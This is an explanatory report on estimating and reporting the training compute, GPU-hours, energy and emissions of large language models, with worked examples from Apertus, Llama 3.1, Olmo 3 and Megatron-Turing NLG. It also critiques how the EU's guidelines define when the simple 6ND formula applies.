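# Reporting the compute and energy used to train large language models

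## What do compute and energy figures for a training run measure?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Its developer trains it by running a large body of text through the network and adjusting the network after each portion. For the largest models, this takes months on thousands of specialised chips. Developers, researchers and regulators describe the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it took (the training compute), the chip time it occupied or the electricity it used. Some laws now impose requirements for models whose training took more than a set number of operations.

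A reader who knows a few facts about the chips, the data centre and the power grid can calculate one of these figures from another, but otherwise has to guess.

### Parameters, tokens and training steps

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them are in large matrices, arranged in layers, and the model processes text by multiplying by one matrix after another. The text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words; 4,096 tokens make about 3,000 words.

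Apertus 70B, an open model from a group of Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, is a useful example because its developers published nearly every figure. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes a network with 70 billion parameters in 80 layers, trained on 15 trillion tokens.

Training software takes the tokens in batches, and each batch makes one training step:

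1. In the forward pass, the model processes the batch and predicts the next token at every position. The software compares the predictions with the real text and computes the loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve.
2. In the backward pass, the software works back through the layers and computes how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. These values are the gradients.
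3. An optimiser then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that should lower the loss.

*Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the third part as θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η·sₜ, where θ is the parameters, η is the learning rate (how far the parameters move in one step) and sₜ is a running value that the optimiser computes from the gradients.

The Apertus team began with batches of 8.4 million tokens and doubled the batch size to 16.8 million after 4.4 trillion tokens, so the run took about 1.1 million steps.

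The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains why. At each layer, the backward pass computes one gradient for the parameters and another for the layer's input, and each requires roughly as much arithmetic as the forward pass through that layer. The optimiser updates the parameters only once per batch, so most estimates ignore that step.

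### FLOP, FLOP/s and "FLOPs"

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Computers store floating-point numbers in a form of scientific notation, with some digits for the value and some for the scale. To multiply an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix, a chip computes m × n entries. Each entry needs k multiplications and about k additions, so the whole product takes about 2mnk FLOP.

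Many chips carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction. Some measuring software counts that instruction as one FLOP, as numerical analysts often did in the 1970s and 1980s. Chip makers usually count it as two when they state a chip's speed, and so does Epoch AI. A common error is to divide a count made under one convention by a speed stated under the other, which gives a running time that is wrong by a factor of two.

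Training compute is an amount, measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The spelling "FLOPs" can stand for either. *Transformer Math 101* (2023), from EleutherAI, a group that trains open language models, uses "FLOPs" for hardware throughput, while many other writers use it as the plural of FLOP. NVIDIA's H100 specifications list the same kind of speed as "teraFLOPS" in one column and "teraFLOPs" in the next. General dictionaries also differ on the usage.

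Confusing a total number of operations with operations per second can lead to false comparisons. *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs*, an online post, proposes FLOP for the total and FLOP/s for the speed. In the discussion under it, a reader quoted someone who had compared the human brain's 10¹⁶ "flops" with the 10²³ "flops" of training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and concluded that GPT-3 had needed ten million times more than the brain. The first number was almost certainly a speed and the second a total. Dividing the second by the first gives ten million seconds, so on these numbers GPT-3's training took as many operations as a brain performs in a little under four months.

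Older papers often report compute in petaFLOP/s-days. Despite the "per second" in its name, the unit measures a total amount of computation. One petaFLOP/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which most people round to 10²⁰.

### GPU-hours, peak throughput and number formats

Most developers train on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many multiplications at once. A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour, so ten GPUs running for 100 hours make 1,000 GPU-hours. The main Apertus 70B run took around 6 million GPU-hours, on 2,048 GPUs at first and 4,096 later.

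A GPU-hour represents more computation on a newer chip than on an older one, so adding up hours from different chips may not give a meaningful total, even within one project. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports on Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Generating training data took 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD chips, which the paper lists separately from the hours on NVIDIA's H100 because the two chips differ too much in capability.

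Peak throughput is the highest speed a chip can reach, according to its maker. For the H100 it is 989 teraFLOP/s (989 × 10¹² FLOP/s) in a common 16-bit number format. One H100 can therefore perform at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, an online guide to compute accounting. NVIDIA's specifications list 1,979 teraFLOP/s for the same format. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, this figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut for matrices with many zeros, and the speed without it is half as high.

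Training runs stay well below the chips' peak speed because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves, though developers define it in more than one way. Apertus 70B used an estimated 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 6 million GPU-hours, an average of about 310 teraFLOP/s per GPU.

Each peak speed applies to a particular numerical precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each value. Using fewer bits saves memory and speeds up arithmetic but increases rounding errors. The speeds below are NVIDIA's figures for one Rubin-generation GPU, without sparsity.

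| Format | Bits per value | Peak throughput, one Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32, of which 8 set the scale and 23 the digits | 0.13 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| BF16 | 16, of which 8 set the scale and 7 the digits | 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| FP8 | 8, in two variants | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| FP4 | 4, with a shared scale for each small block of values | 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |

A multiplication counts as one FLOP in every number format, but GPUs process some formats faster than others. Two runs with equal training compute may therefore need very different amounts of GPU time, and a reader has to know the format to convert between compute and GPU time.

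Developers also mix formats within a run. The Apertus team switched from BF16 to FP8 late in training, which raised throughput by about 26%, but the loss rose sharply after some 300 billion tokens and they went back to BF16. Training in FP4 can also become unstable. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) reports training models of 8 and 30 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, mostly in FP4, with losses within about 1.2% and 0.8% of those with BF16. The team had to keep the last 15% of the layers in BF16. When they put every layer of the smaller model into FP4, training became unstable after 300 billion tokens.

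### Kilowatt-hours and PUE

A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the energy a device uses when it draws 1,000 watts for an hour, and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kWh. An H100 draws up to 700 watts.

The building uses electricity too, mainly for cooling and power distribution. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, the building uses another 0.2 kWh for every kilowatt-hour that the computing equipment uses. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) puts the industry average at 1.52 and notes that new, large facilities routinely report 1.3 or less. Google reports 1.09 across its data centres for 2025.

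PUE counts the CPUs, memory and network equipment in and between the servers as computing equipment, so an estimate that multiplies the GPU's power by PUE alone leaves them out. Morrison and colleagues correct for this by multiplying measured GPU power by 1.74 before they apply a PUE of 1.2. Together these slightly more than double the GPU figure.

### From model size to carbon

The quantities form a chain:

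- Parameters and tokens give FLOP, at roughly six FLOP per parameter per token.
- FLOP divided by the achieved FLOP/s of one GPU gives GPU-seconds, and 3,600 of those make a GPU-hour.
- GPU-hours times the power per GPU (with its share of the server), times PUE, gives kilowatt-hours.
- Kilowatt-hours times the carbon intensity of the grid, which depends on its mix of power stations, gives the emissions.

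*Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives formulas for most of this chain to estimate emissions for the models on Hugging Face. According to *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026), most research on training emissions follows similar steps from GPU-hours onwards, because data on the GPUs' exact power consumption is missing.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens, in 120,000 steps of a million tokens each, using ten GPUs.

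| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 × 2 billion × 120 billion | 1.44 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| GPU time | 1.44 × 10²¹ ÷ (400 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 3,600 s) | 1,000 GPU-hours, or 100 hours on ten GPUs |
| Computing energy | 1,000 hours × 0.8 kW | 800 kWh |
| Data centre energy | 800 kWh × PUE of 1.25 | 1,000 kWh |
| Emissions | 1,000 kWh × 0.4 kg of CO₂ per kWh | 400 kg of CO₂ |

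If poor networking halves the achieved speed, the run takes 2,000 GPU-hours. If the GPUs still draw the same power while they wait, the energy and emissions double. The training compute stays at 1.44 × 10²¹ FLOP because the model and data are unchanged.

The local electricity grid can affect emissions more than any of these factors. Training the shared base of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models took 1.12 million GPU-hours in Texas. Morrison and colleagues calculate that this used 1.51 GWh and emitted 503 tonnes of CO₂, or about 450 grams per GPU-hour. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) gives 36.7 grams per GPU-hour for Lucie 7B, a French model. Both projects used H100s. The French figure is about a twelfth of the Texas one, even though nearly half of it comes from manufacturing the hardware, which the Texas figure excludes.

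Published figures do not always agree with each other as the invented ones do. For Apertus 70B, Hernández-Cano and colleagues assume 560 watts per module (a GPU with its attached processor) and arrive at 5 GWh, but six million GPU-hours at 560 watts come to only 3.4 GWh. The 5 GWh instead matches the team's estimate, in the same passage, that 4,096 GPUs could realistically train the model in about 90 days with overheads included, which comes to 8.8 million GPU-hours. The figures do agree in the report on the next version, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), where roughly 2 million logged GPU-hours at 560 watts come to 1.1 GWh.

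Neither Apertus estimate accounts for power usage effectiveness (PUE). The Olmo 3 figure is equivalent to 1.35 kWh per GPU-hour, while the Apertus assumption is 0.56 kWh. Much of the difference comes from how much of the data centre each team counted, so comparing the two energy totals directly would make Apertus's training look far more energy-efficient than it was.

### The case for reporting compute

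Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu (2023) make the best-known argument for disclosure in *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion piece in the *Communications of the ACM*. They found that none of the papers that won prizes or honourable mentions at three leading AI conferences in 2021 had stated their compute unambiguously. They argue that training compute is among the best predictors of what a model can do, and that publishing it would help others repeat experiments and separate the effect of scale from that of better algorithms. They say it would also show who can afford to train the largest models and give regulators a quantity to which they can attach safety reviews. They ask for the total FLOP of the final training run, together with the number format. They concede that counting earlier experiments as well would be more rigorous but harder, and they reject training time and hardware alone as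 a substitute.

Energy and carbon need figures separate from compute, because two training runs with equal FLOP can use different amounts of electricity. Few researchers report these figures. In *Position*, which calls for routine carbon reporting, Chiu examined 1,000 papers from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning and found that 1.8% reported a carbon footprint.

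## How is training compute calculated from parameters and tokens?

The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token is usually written as a formula:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute in FLOP, C, can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For Apertus 70B, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 6.5% below its developers' estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴. This type of calculation is called an architecture-based estimate. The formula requires no information about the chips, so a developer can apply it before training starts.

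### Six operations per parameter per token

Between layers, a model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector. The length of that vector is the model's width, or hidden size. Each layer multiplies this vector by its matrices.

To multiply a vector by a matrix, the chip uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model with the design of Meta's Llama 3. Some of its matrices turn a vector of 4,096 values into one of 14,336, so each of these has 58.7 million parameters and takes 117 million FLOP per token.

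The two gradients that the backward pass computes for each matrix take another 2 FLOP each:

| Step | What the chip multiplies | FLOP per parameter per token |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | The layer's input by the parameters | 2 |
| Backward pass, gradient for the input | The output's gradient by the parameters | 2 |
| Backward pass, gradient for the parameters | The output's gradient by the layer's input | 2 |

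The gradient for the input goes back to the previous layer, which uses it in its own backward pass. Together the three products take 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and multiplying by the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D gives the total training compute.

The usual reference for this formula is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), an OpenAI study of how a model's loss depends on its size, data and compute. They leave biases, normalisation and other steps that handle each value separately out of the count, because these take very little arithmetic compared with the matrix products.

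### Which parameters count

A model's embedding matrix has one row for every token in its vocabulary. The software looks up the row for each incoming token, which takes almost no arithmetic. The model then multiplies the last layer's output by the unembedding matrix, which is the same size, to get a score for every possible next token. That step takes as much arithmetic per parameter as any other matrix product. Some models use a single matrix for both steps.

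Kaplan and colleagues exclude embeddings from N, and they exclude the output step from C as well, because their results then followed cleaner curves. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model, includes everything. It even counts the table lookup as if it were a full matrix product, according to a comparison in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). Hu removes the input table and keeps the output matrix, which is closest to the arithmetic that the chips perform. For Hu's model, the choice changes the result by up to 15%:

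| Parameters included in N | N | 6N, per token |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 8.03 billion | 48.2 billion FLOP |
| All except the input table | 7.50 billion | 45.0 billion FLOP |
| The layers only | 6.98 billion | 41.9 billion FLOP |

In very small models, most of the parameters are embeddings. One model in the OpenAI study had two layers and a width of 128, which makes about 393,000 parameters without embeddings. The embeddings for its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens added another 6.4 million. The output step of such a model takes about 16 times as much arithmetic as all the operations included in 6ND. In the study's largest models, with about 1.5 billion parameters, the embedding matrix added only around 5%.

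The definition of compute matters most to researchers who train small models and extrapolate to large ones. They fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from compute, and its exponent depends on how they count compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits the same training runs with three compute formulas. Including the embeddings gives the steepest curve, because they make up a larger share of the compute in small models than in large ones. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes the same difference in definitions between the OpenAI study and the Chinchilla paper, two influential studies of how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data.

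### Which tokens count

D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. It equals the number of tokens in the dataset times the number of epochs, or passes through the data. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, writes the formula with epochs as a separate factor.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, give the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs. The model processed about 10 trillion tokens in total, so 6ND gives about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP (the guidelines give 1.5 × 10²³). Mistakenly using 61 billion tokens as D would give 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the 10²³ FLOP above which the guidelines generally treat a language model as general-purpose.

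Multiplying the batch size in tokens by the number of training steps gives the total number of tokens processed, including repeated text, which the dataset size leaves out. Kaplan and colleagues use this product in their compute formula. Their standard run had 250,000 steps of 512 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, or 131 billion tokens. The training data contained about 22 billion tokens, so the model saw each text about six times.

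### The attention term

Each layer also has an attention step, which combines a token's vector with information from other tokens in the same sequence. Part of this computation uses no parameters, so 6ND leaves it out.

The layer first uses parameter matrices, which N includes, to compute three vectors for each token, called the query, the key and the value. Two further operations depend on the sequence length. In the formulas below, n is the number of tokens in the sequence and d is the model's width.

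1. The chip compares the token's query with the key of every token in the sequence. Each comparison takes d multiplications and about d additions, so n comparisons take 2nd FLOP.
2. It then adds up the values of all n tokens, each weighted by the result of its comparison. This takes another 2nd FLOP.

The forward pass takes 4nd FLOP per token in each layer. The backward pass takes twice that, 8nd, for a total of 12nd.

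However, a language model that predicts the next token can use only the tokens before it, which on average make up half the sequence. If the software skips the other half, the total falls from 12nd to 6nd. Researchers use both figures, and this report calls 12nd the full count and 6nd the causal count. *Distillation Scaling Laws* notes that the OpenAI formula matches the causal count and the Chinchilla formula matches the full count. It uses the causal count, which it considers closer to good current practice. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) also uses the causal count, and describes attention as the only non-negligible source of error in 6ND. Hu uses the full count.

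To see when attention matters, compare it with the arithmetic for the parameters. In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues describe, each layer has four attention matrices with d² parameters each and two larger matrices with 4d² each. That makes 12d² parameters, which take 72d² FLOP per token. The ratio of attention to parameter arithmetic is then:

- causal count: 6nd ÷ 72d² = n ÷ 12d
- full count: 12nd ÷ 72d² = n ÷ 6d

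The number of layers cancels out, so attention's share depends only on the sequence length and the width. It doubles when the sequence length doubles and halves when the width doubles. Modern designs have somewhat more or fewer than 12d² parameters per layer, so the share is approximate for a real model.

Counting the compute used by attention can also change the conclusions of scaling research. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* tries a definition of model size that includes this compute. For the amount of compute used to train Chinchilla, this raises the predicted optimal model size by about 16 billion parameters. The paper does not settle which definition gives better predictions.

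### Llama 3.1 405B and an 8-billion-parameter model

Hu trains on sequences of 8,192 tokens. The model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096.

| Part | Calculation | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, without the input table | 6 × 7.505 billion | 45.0 billion |
| Attention, full count | 12 × 32 layers × 4,096 × 8,192 | 12.9 billion |
| Total | | 57.9 billion |

Attention adds about 29% to the parameter term, or would add 14% with the causal count. The longest runs used 160 billion tokens, which comes to 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The simple formula with all 8.03 billion parameters gives 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

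Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model from Meta, has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula 6ND gives the same figure for 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues compare this figure with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They put the difference at about 6% and recommend the simple formula for most purposes.

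About 95% of the training used sequences of around 8,000 tokens, and the rest used sequences of around 131,000. With the causal count, attention adds 4% to the parameter term for the shorter sequences and 67% for the longer ones. The weighted average is about 7%, which is enough to explain the difference between the two figures. Nearly half of the attention compute comes from the 5% of training on long sequences. With the full count, attention would add about 15%, and the total would be about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

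The detailed figure for Llama 3.1 405B therefore appears to use the causal count, while the 29% for the 8-billion-parameter model uses the full count, so comparing 29% with 6% or 7% exaggerates the effect of model size. The table below shows how much attention adds to the parameter term for each model under both counts.

| Tokens per sequence | 8B model, causal | 8B model, full | 405B model, causal | 405B model, full |
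|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 4% | 7% | 1% | 2% |
| 8,192 | 14% | 29% | 4% | 8% |
| 32,768 | 57% | 114% | 17% | 33% |
| 131,072 | 229% | 458% | 67% | 134% |

At equal sequence length, attention adds proportionally about three and a half times as much compute to the smaller model as to the larger one, mainly because the larger model is four times as wide.

Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula, based on the model's layers and the batch and sequence sizes, if developers begin to train mainly on sequences of more than 100,000 tokens. That threshold is too high for a model as narrow as Hu's, for which 6ND leaves out more than a third of the arithmetic at 32,768 tokens, even with the causal count. A detailed estimate also requires the typical length of the training texts, which outsiders may not know.

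### Mixture-of-experts models and sparsity

In a dense model, every token passes through all the layers' parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative blocks, called experts, in some or all of its layers. A small network selects a few of them for each token, and the chip does no arithmetic for the others, so N has to be the number of active parameters, those the model uses for a given token.

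Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 400 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active, and trains on 10 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 20 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total number of parameters would give 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the correct figure. An accurate estimate of such a model's compute therefore requires an accurate count of its active parameters.

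Attention can also take a larger share of compute than the formula n ÷ 12d gives when a mixture-of-experts model has few active parameters for its width. Attention compute depends on the number of layers, the width and the sequence length, so using fewer experts per token does not reduce it.

*Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a draft from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, defined the parameter count as the parameters active in each forward pass. The final guidelines instead use all parameters and restrict the formula to "some dense large" language models. For other models, the developer can multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which again depends on the active parameters.

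Some chips can also skip individual parameters. In NVIDIA's 2:4 pattern, half the parameters in each small group are zero, and the chip skips the multiplications that involve them. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the operations on non-zero parameters. Setting parameters to zero only after training doesn't change the training compute.

Models can also use a parameter more than once per input. For example, an image model may apply the same small filter across the whole picture, so its compute depends on the size of the image, and 6ND gives a result that is far too low.

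### Frozen parameters and forward-only passes

Developers often adapt a finished model by training only some of its parameters and leaving the rest frozen. A frozen matrix still takes 2 FLOP per parameter in the forward pass. It usually takes another 2 in the backward pass, because earlier layers need the gradient for its input. The chip can skip the gradient for the matrix's own parameters. The compute is then:

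C ≈ (4 × all parameters + 2 × trained parameters) × D

If a developer freezes a 70-billion-parameter model and trains 700 million additional parameters, each token takes about 284 billion FLOP. Training all 70.7 billion parameters would take about 424 billion, so training only 1% of them saves about a third of the arithmetic. The saving is larger if all the trained parameters are in the last layers, because the backward pass can stop before it reaches the earlier frozen layers, which then take only 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

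Erben and colleagues give a similar formula in their annex, but it uses "active" parameters instead of the trained parameters in the formula above. Elsewhere in their study, they use "active" to mean the parameters that a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token. With that meaning, the formula gives wrong results. All parameters in a dense model are active, so the formula would return 6ND no matter how many the developer had frozen.

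Some stages of training also run a model forwards without updating it, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and training then updates the model according to how good they were. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate the answers, one through a fixed reference model, and then a normal training pass. If both models are the same size, that comes to 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 FLOP per parameter for each generated token. Whether all of it belongs in the reported total depends on the standard the developer follows.

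### The size test in the Commission's guidelines

The European Commission allows the formula for "large" models, which footnote 13 of its guidelines defines as those with significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in their input context. According to the footnote, this ensures that the context-dependent arithmetic is negligible. The footnote cites footnote 16 as support, but the guidelines have no footnote 16. The AI Office's draft had the same test, with a direct link to the OpenAI study, which the guidelines cite in footnote 14.

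Kaplan and colleagues compare the model's width, d, with one twelfth of the context length, n. Their condition, d > n ÷ 12, follows from the ratio of attention arithmetic to parameter arithmetic, which is n ÷ 12d. The two amounts are equal when d = n ÷ 12, so attention is negligible only when the width is many times larger than that, as it was for most of the models in their study. The Commission's footnote seems to use the number of parameters instead of the width by mistake.

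The two tests give very different results because a model's width is in the thousands, while its parameter count is in the billions. One twelfth of a 131,072-token context is about 10,923.

| Model | Width | Passes the width test? | Parameters | Passes the footnote's test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu's 8B model | 4,096 | No | 8.03 billion | Yes, by a factor of about 735,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | Yes, by a factor of 1.5 | 405 billion | Yes, by a factor of about 37 million |

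In practice, every language model passes the footnote's test, including those for which 6ND is badly wrong. A model with a billion parameters would need a context of 12 billion tokens to fail. Even the two-layer model from the OpenAI study, with 393,000 parameters, would pass at a context of a million tokens.

The number of parameters, N, can be used to test whether attention is negligible, but the test must also include the number of layers and the width. With the causal count, attention is negligible if N is much larger than layers × width × context length. For Hu's model, which has 7.5 billion parameters, this product is 1.07 billion at 8,192 tokens, about a seventh of N, which matches the 14% in the table above. At 131,072 tokens, the product is 17 billion, more than twice N.

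The mistake makes little difference for models trained mostly on sequences of a few thousand tokens. The guidelines also accept any method the developer judges accurate to within 30%, and the simple formula, 6ND, is within that margin for both Llama models at the sequence lengths their developers used. But for an 8-billion-parameter model trained entirely on sequences of 131,072 tokens, 6ND would give less than a third of the actual compute, even though the model would pass the footnote's test.

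## How many operations per second does each GPU deliver?

To convert training compute into GPU time, a reader needs to know how many operations per second each GPU performs in practice. Developers usually calculate how many operations a training step takes, then divide by the step's duration and the number of GPUs. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) gives a common formula for the number of operations. Megatron-LM is NVIDIA's open-source software for training language models across many GPUs.

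F = 96Bslh²(1 + s/6h + V/16lh)

F is the number of FLOP in one training step. The other symbols describe the batch and the model:

- B is the batch size, counted in sequences and not in tokens.
- s is the number of tokens in each sequence (n in the attention formulas above).
- l is the number of layers.
- h is the hidden size, or width (d in the attention formulas above).
- V is the vocabulary size.

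### The operations in one layer

Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. A batch contains B × s tokens, so multiplying all of them by a matrix with h² parameters takes 2Bsh² FLOP.

| Operation in the forward pass | FLOP per layer |
|---|---|
| Attention: computing queries, keys and values (three matrices) | 6Bsh² |
| Attention: comparing queries with keys | 2Bs²h |
| Attention: adding up the weighted values | 2Bs²h |
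| Attention: multiplying the result by an output matrix | 2Bsh² |
| Feed-forward: two matrices with 4h² parameters each | 16Bsh² |
| Total | 24Bsh² + 4Bs²h |

Narayanan and colleagues use the full count for the two attention operations with s².

The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. The formula also includes a second forward pass, because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of the first one (the activations), and a large model produces more of these than the GPUs can store. With activation recomputation, the software keeps only some of them and repeats the forward pass to recover the rest. Each layer then takes four times the forward total:

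4 × (24Bsh² + 4Bs²h) = 96Bsh² + 16Bs²h

Recomputation takes time but allows larger batches. Narayanan and colleagues found that it lowered the throughput of a 145-billion-parameter model by up to 33% at small batch sizes. At large batch sizes, which required recomputation, throughput was up to twice the best they achieved without it.

### The output layer

After the last layer, multiplying by the unembedding matrix, which has hV parameters, takes 2BshV FLOP in the forward pass and 4BshV in the backward pass. The software does not repeat this step, so the total for a model with l layers is:

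F = 96Bslh² + 16Bs²lh + 6BshV

Dividing the second and third terms by the first gives s/6h and V/16lh, the two fractions in the original formula. Narayanan and colleagues call the formula's total a lower bound because it counts only the matrix products, but they expect it to be close to the true number.

Without recomputation, each layer takes three times the forward total instead of four, and 96 becomes 72. The output layer takes as many operations as before, so its fraction changes to V/12lh:

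F = 72Bslh²(1 + s/6h + V/12lh)

A layer of this design has about 12h² parameters, so the coefficient 72 corresponds to the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and 96 corresponds to 8. For the same step time, the formula with 96 gives a throughput about a third higher.

### Results from 2021

If a step takes t seconds on n GPUs, the throughput of each GPU is:

X = F ÷ (t × n)

Narayanan and colleagues measured ten models on NVIDIA's A100, which has a peak of 312 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit formats. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, ran at 137 teraFLOP/s per GPU on 32 GPUs, or 44% of the peak. The largest, with a trillion parameters, ran at 163 teraFLOP/s per GPU on 3,072 GPUs, or 52%. The step times included data loading, the optimiser and communication between GPUs. The operation count included recomputation, and excluding it from the count would reduce the 163 teraFLOP/s to about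 122.

These speeds depended heavily on the software. For a 175-billion-parameter model, merging groups of small operations raised throughput from 113 to 135 teraFLOP/s. The team also tested ZeRO-3, a method that spreads the parameters over all the GPUs and gathers each layer's parameters when that layer runs. Alone, ZeRO-3 reached 44 teraFLOP/s per GPU on 1,536 GPUs, while the team's method reached 141 with the same model and number of GPUs.

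### A worked example: Megatron-Turing NLG 530B

Microsoft and NVIDIA used this software to train a dense model with 530 billion parameters, 105 layers and a hidden size of 20,480. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, report that on 280 servers with eight A100s each, a step with a batch of 1,920 sequences of 2,048 tokens took 60.1 seconds, and each GPU delivered 126 teraFLOP/s.

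*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) gives the vocabulary size as 51,200. An earlier NVIDIA paper, *Megatron-LM* (2019), explains that the developers padded the original vocabulary of 50,257 tokens to this size, a multiple of 1,024, so that the matrix products would run efficiently on up to eight GPUs.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
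|---|---|---|
| Tokens per step, Bs | 1,920 × 2,048 | 3,932,160 |
| Main term, 96Bslh² | 96 × 3,932,160 × 105 × 20,480² | 1.6625 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Attention fraction, s/6h | 2,048 ÷ (6 × 20,480) | 0.0167 |
| Output fraction, V/16lh | 51,200 ÷ (16 × 105 × 20,480) | 0.0015 |
| Operations per step, F | 1.6625 × 10¹⁹ × 1.0182 | 1.693 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Throughput of all GPUs | 1.693 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 60.1 s | 2.82 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
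| Throughput per GPU | 2.82 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 2,240 | 126 × 10¹² FLOP/s |

The result matches the reported 126 teraFLOP/s, so the published figure includes recomputation.

Smith and colleagues also timed the same batch on 420 servers instead of 280. The step took 44.4 seconds, and throughput fell to 113 teraFLOP/s per GPU. This is partly because the software divides the layers into 35 stages on different GPUs and passes the batch through them in small portions, called micro-batches, so some stages sit idle at the start and end of each step. With m micro-batches and p stages, the pipeline runs at m ÷ (m + p − 1) of its ideal speed.

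On 280 servers, the software runs eight copies of the model, each processing 240 sequences per step. On 420 servers, it runs twelve copies with 160 sequences each. If every micro-batch is one sequence, the pipeline's efficiency falls from 88% to 82%, which accounts for about half of the drop in throughput.

Korthikanti and colleagues later ran a model of the same size on 2,240 A100s with most of the recomputation removed. A step with 2,240 sequences took 39.15 seconds. The formula with 72 gives 169 teraFLOP/s per GPU for this run and 94 for the original one, so the newer software did about 1.8 times as much of the necessary arithmetic per second. Comparing 169 with the published 126 would make the improvement look much smaller, because only the 126 includes recomputation. (Utilisation figures have the same problem: HFU includes recomputation and MFU does not.)

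### Throughput on newer GPUs

The GPUs that followed the A100 deliver several times as many operations per second, partly because developers now do much of the arithmetic in 8-bit formats. The measurements below, all of mixture-of-experts models, come from *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* by Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI, and *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* by Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA.

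| Source | Total parameters | GPUs | TeraFLOP/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* | 671 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 1,024 H100 | 368 |
| *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* | 671 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 256 GB200 | 1,048 |
| Tao and colleagues | 1.2 trillion | 512 B300 | 858 |
| Fan and colleagues | 2 trillion | 12,288 GB300 | 1,060 |

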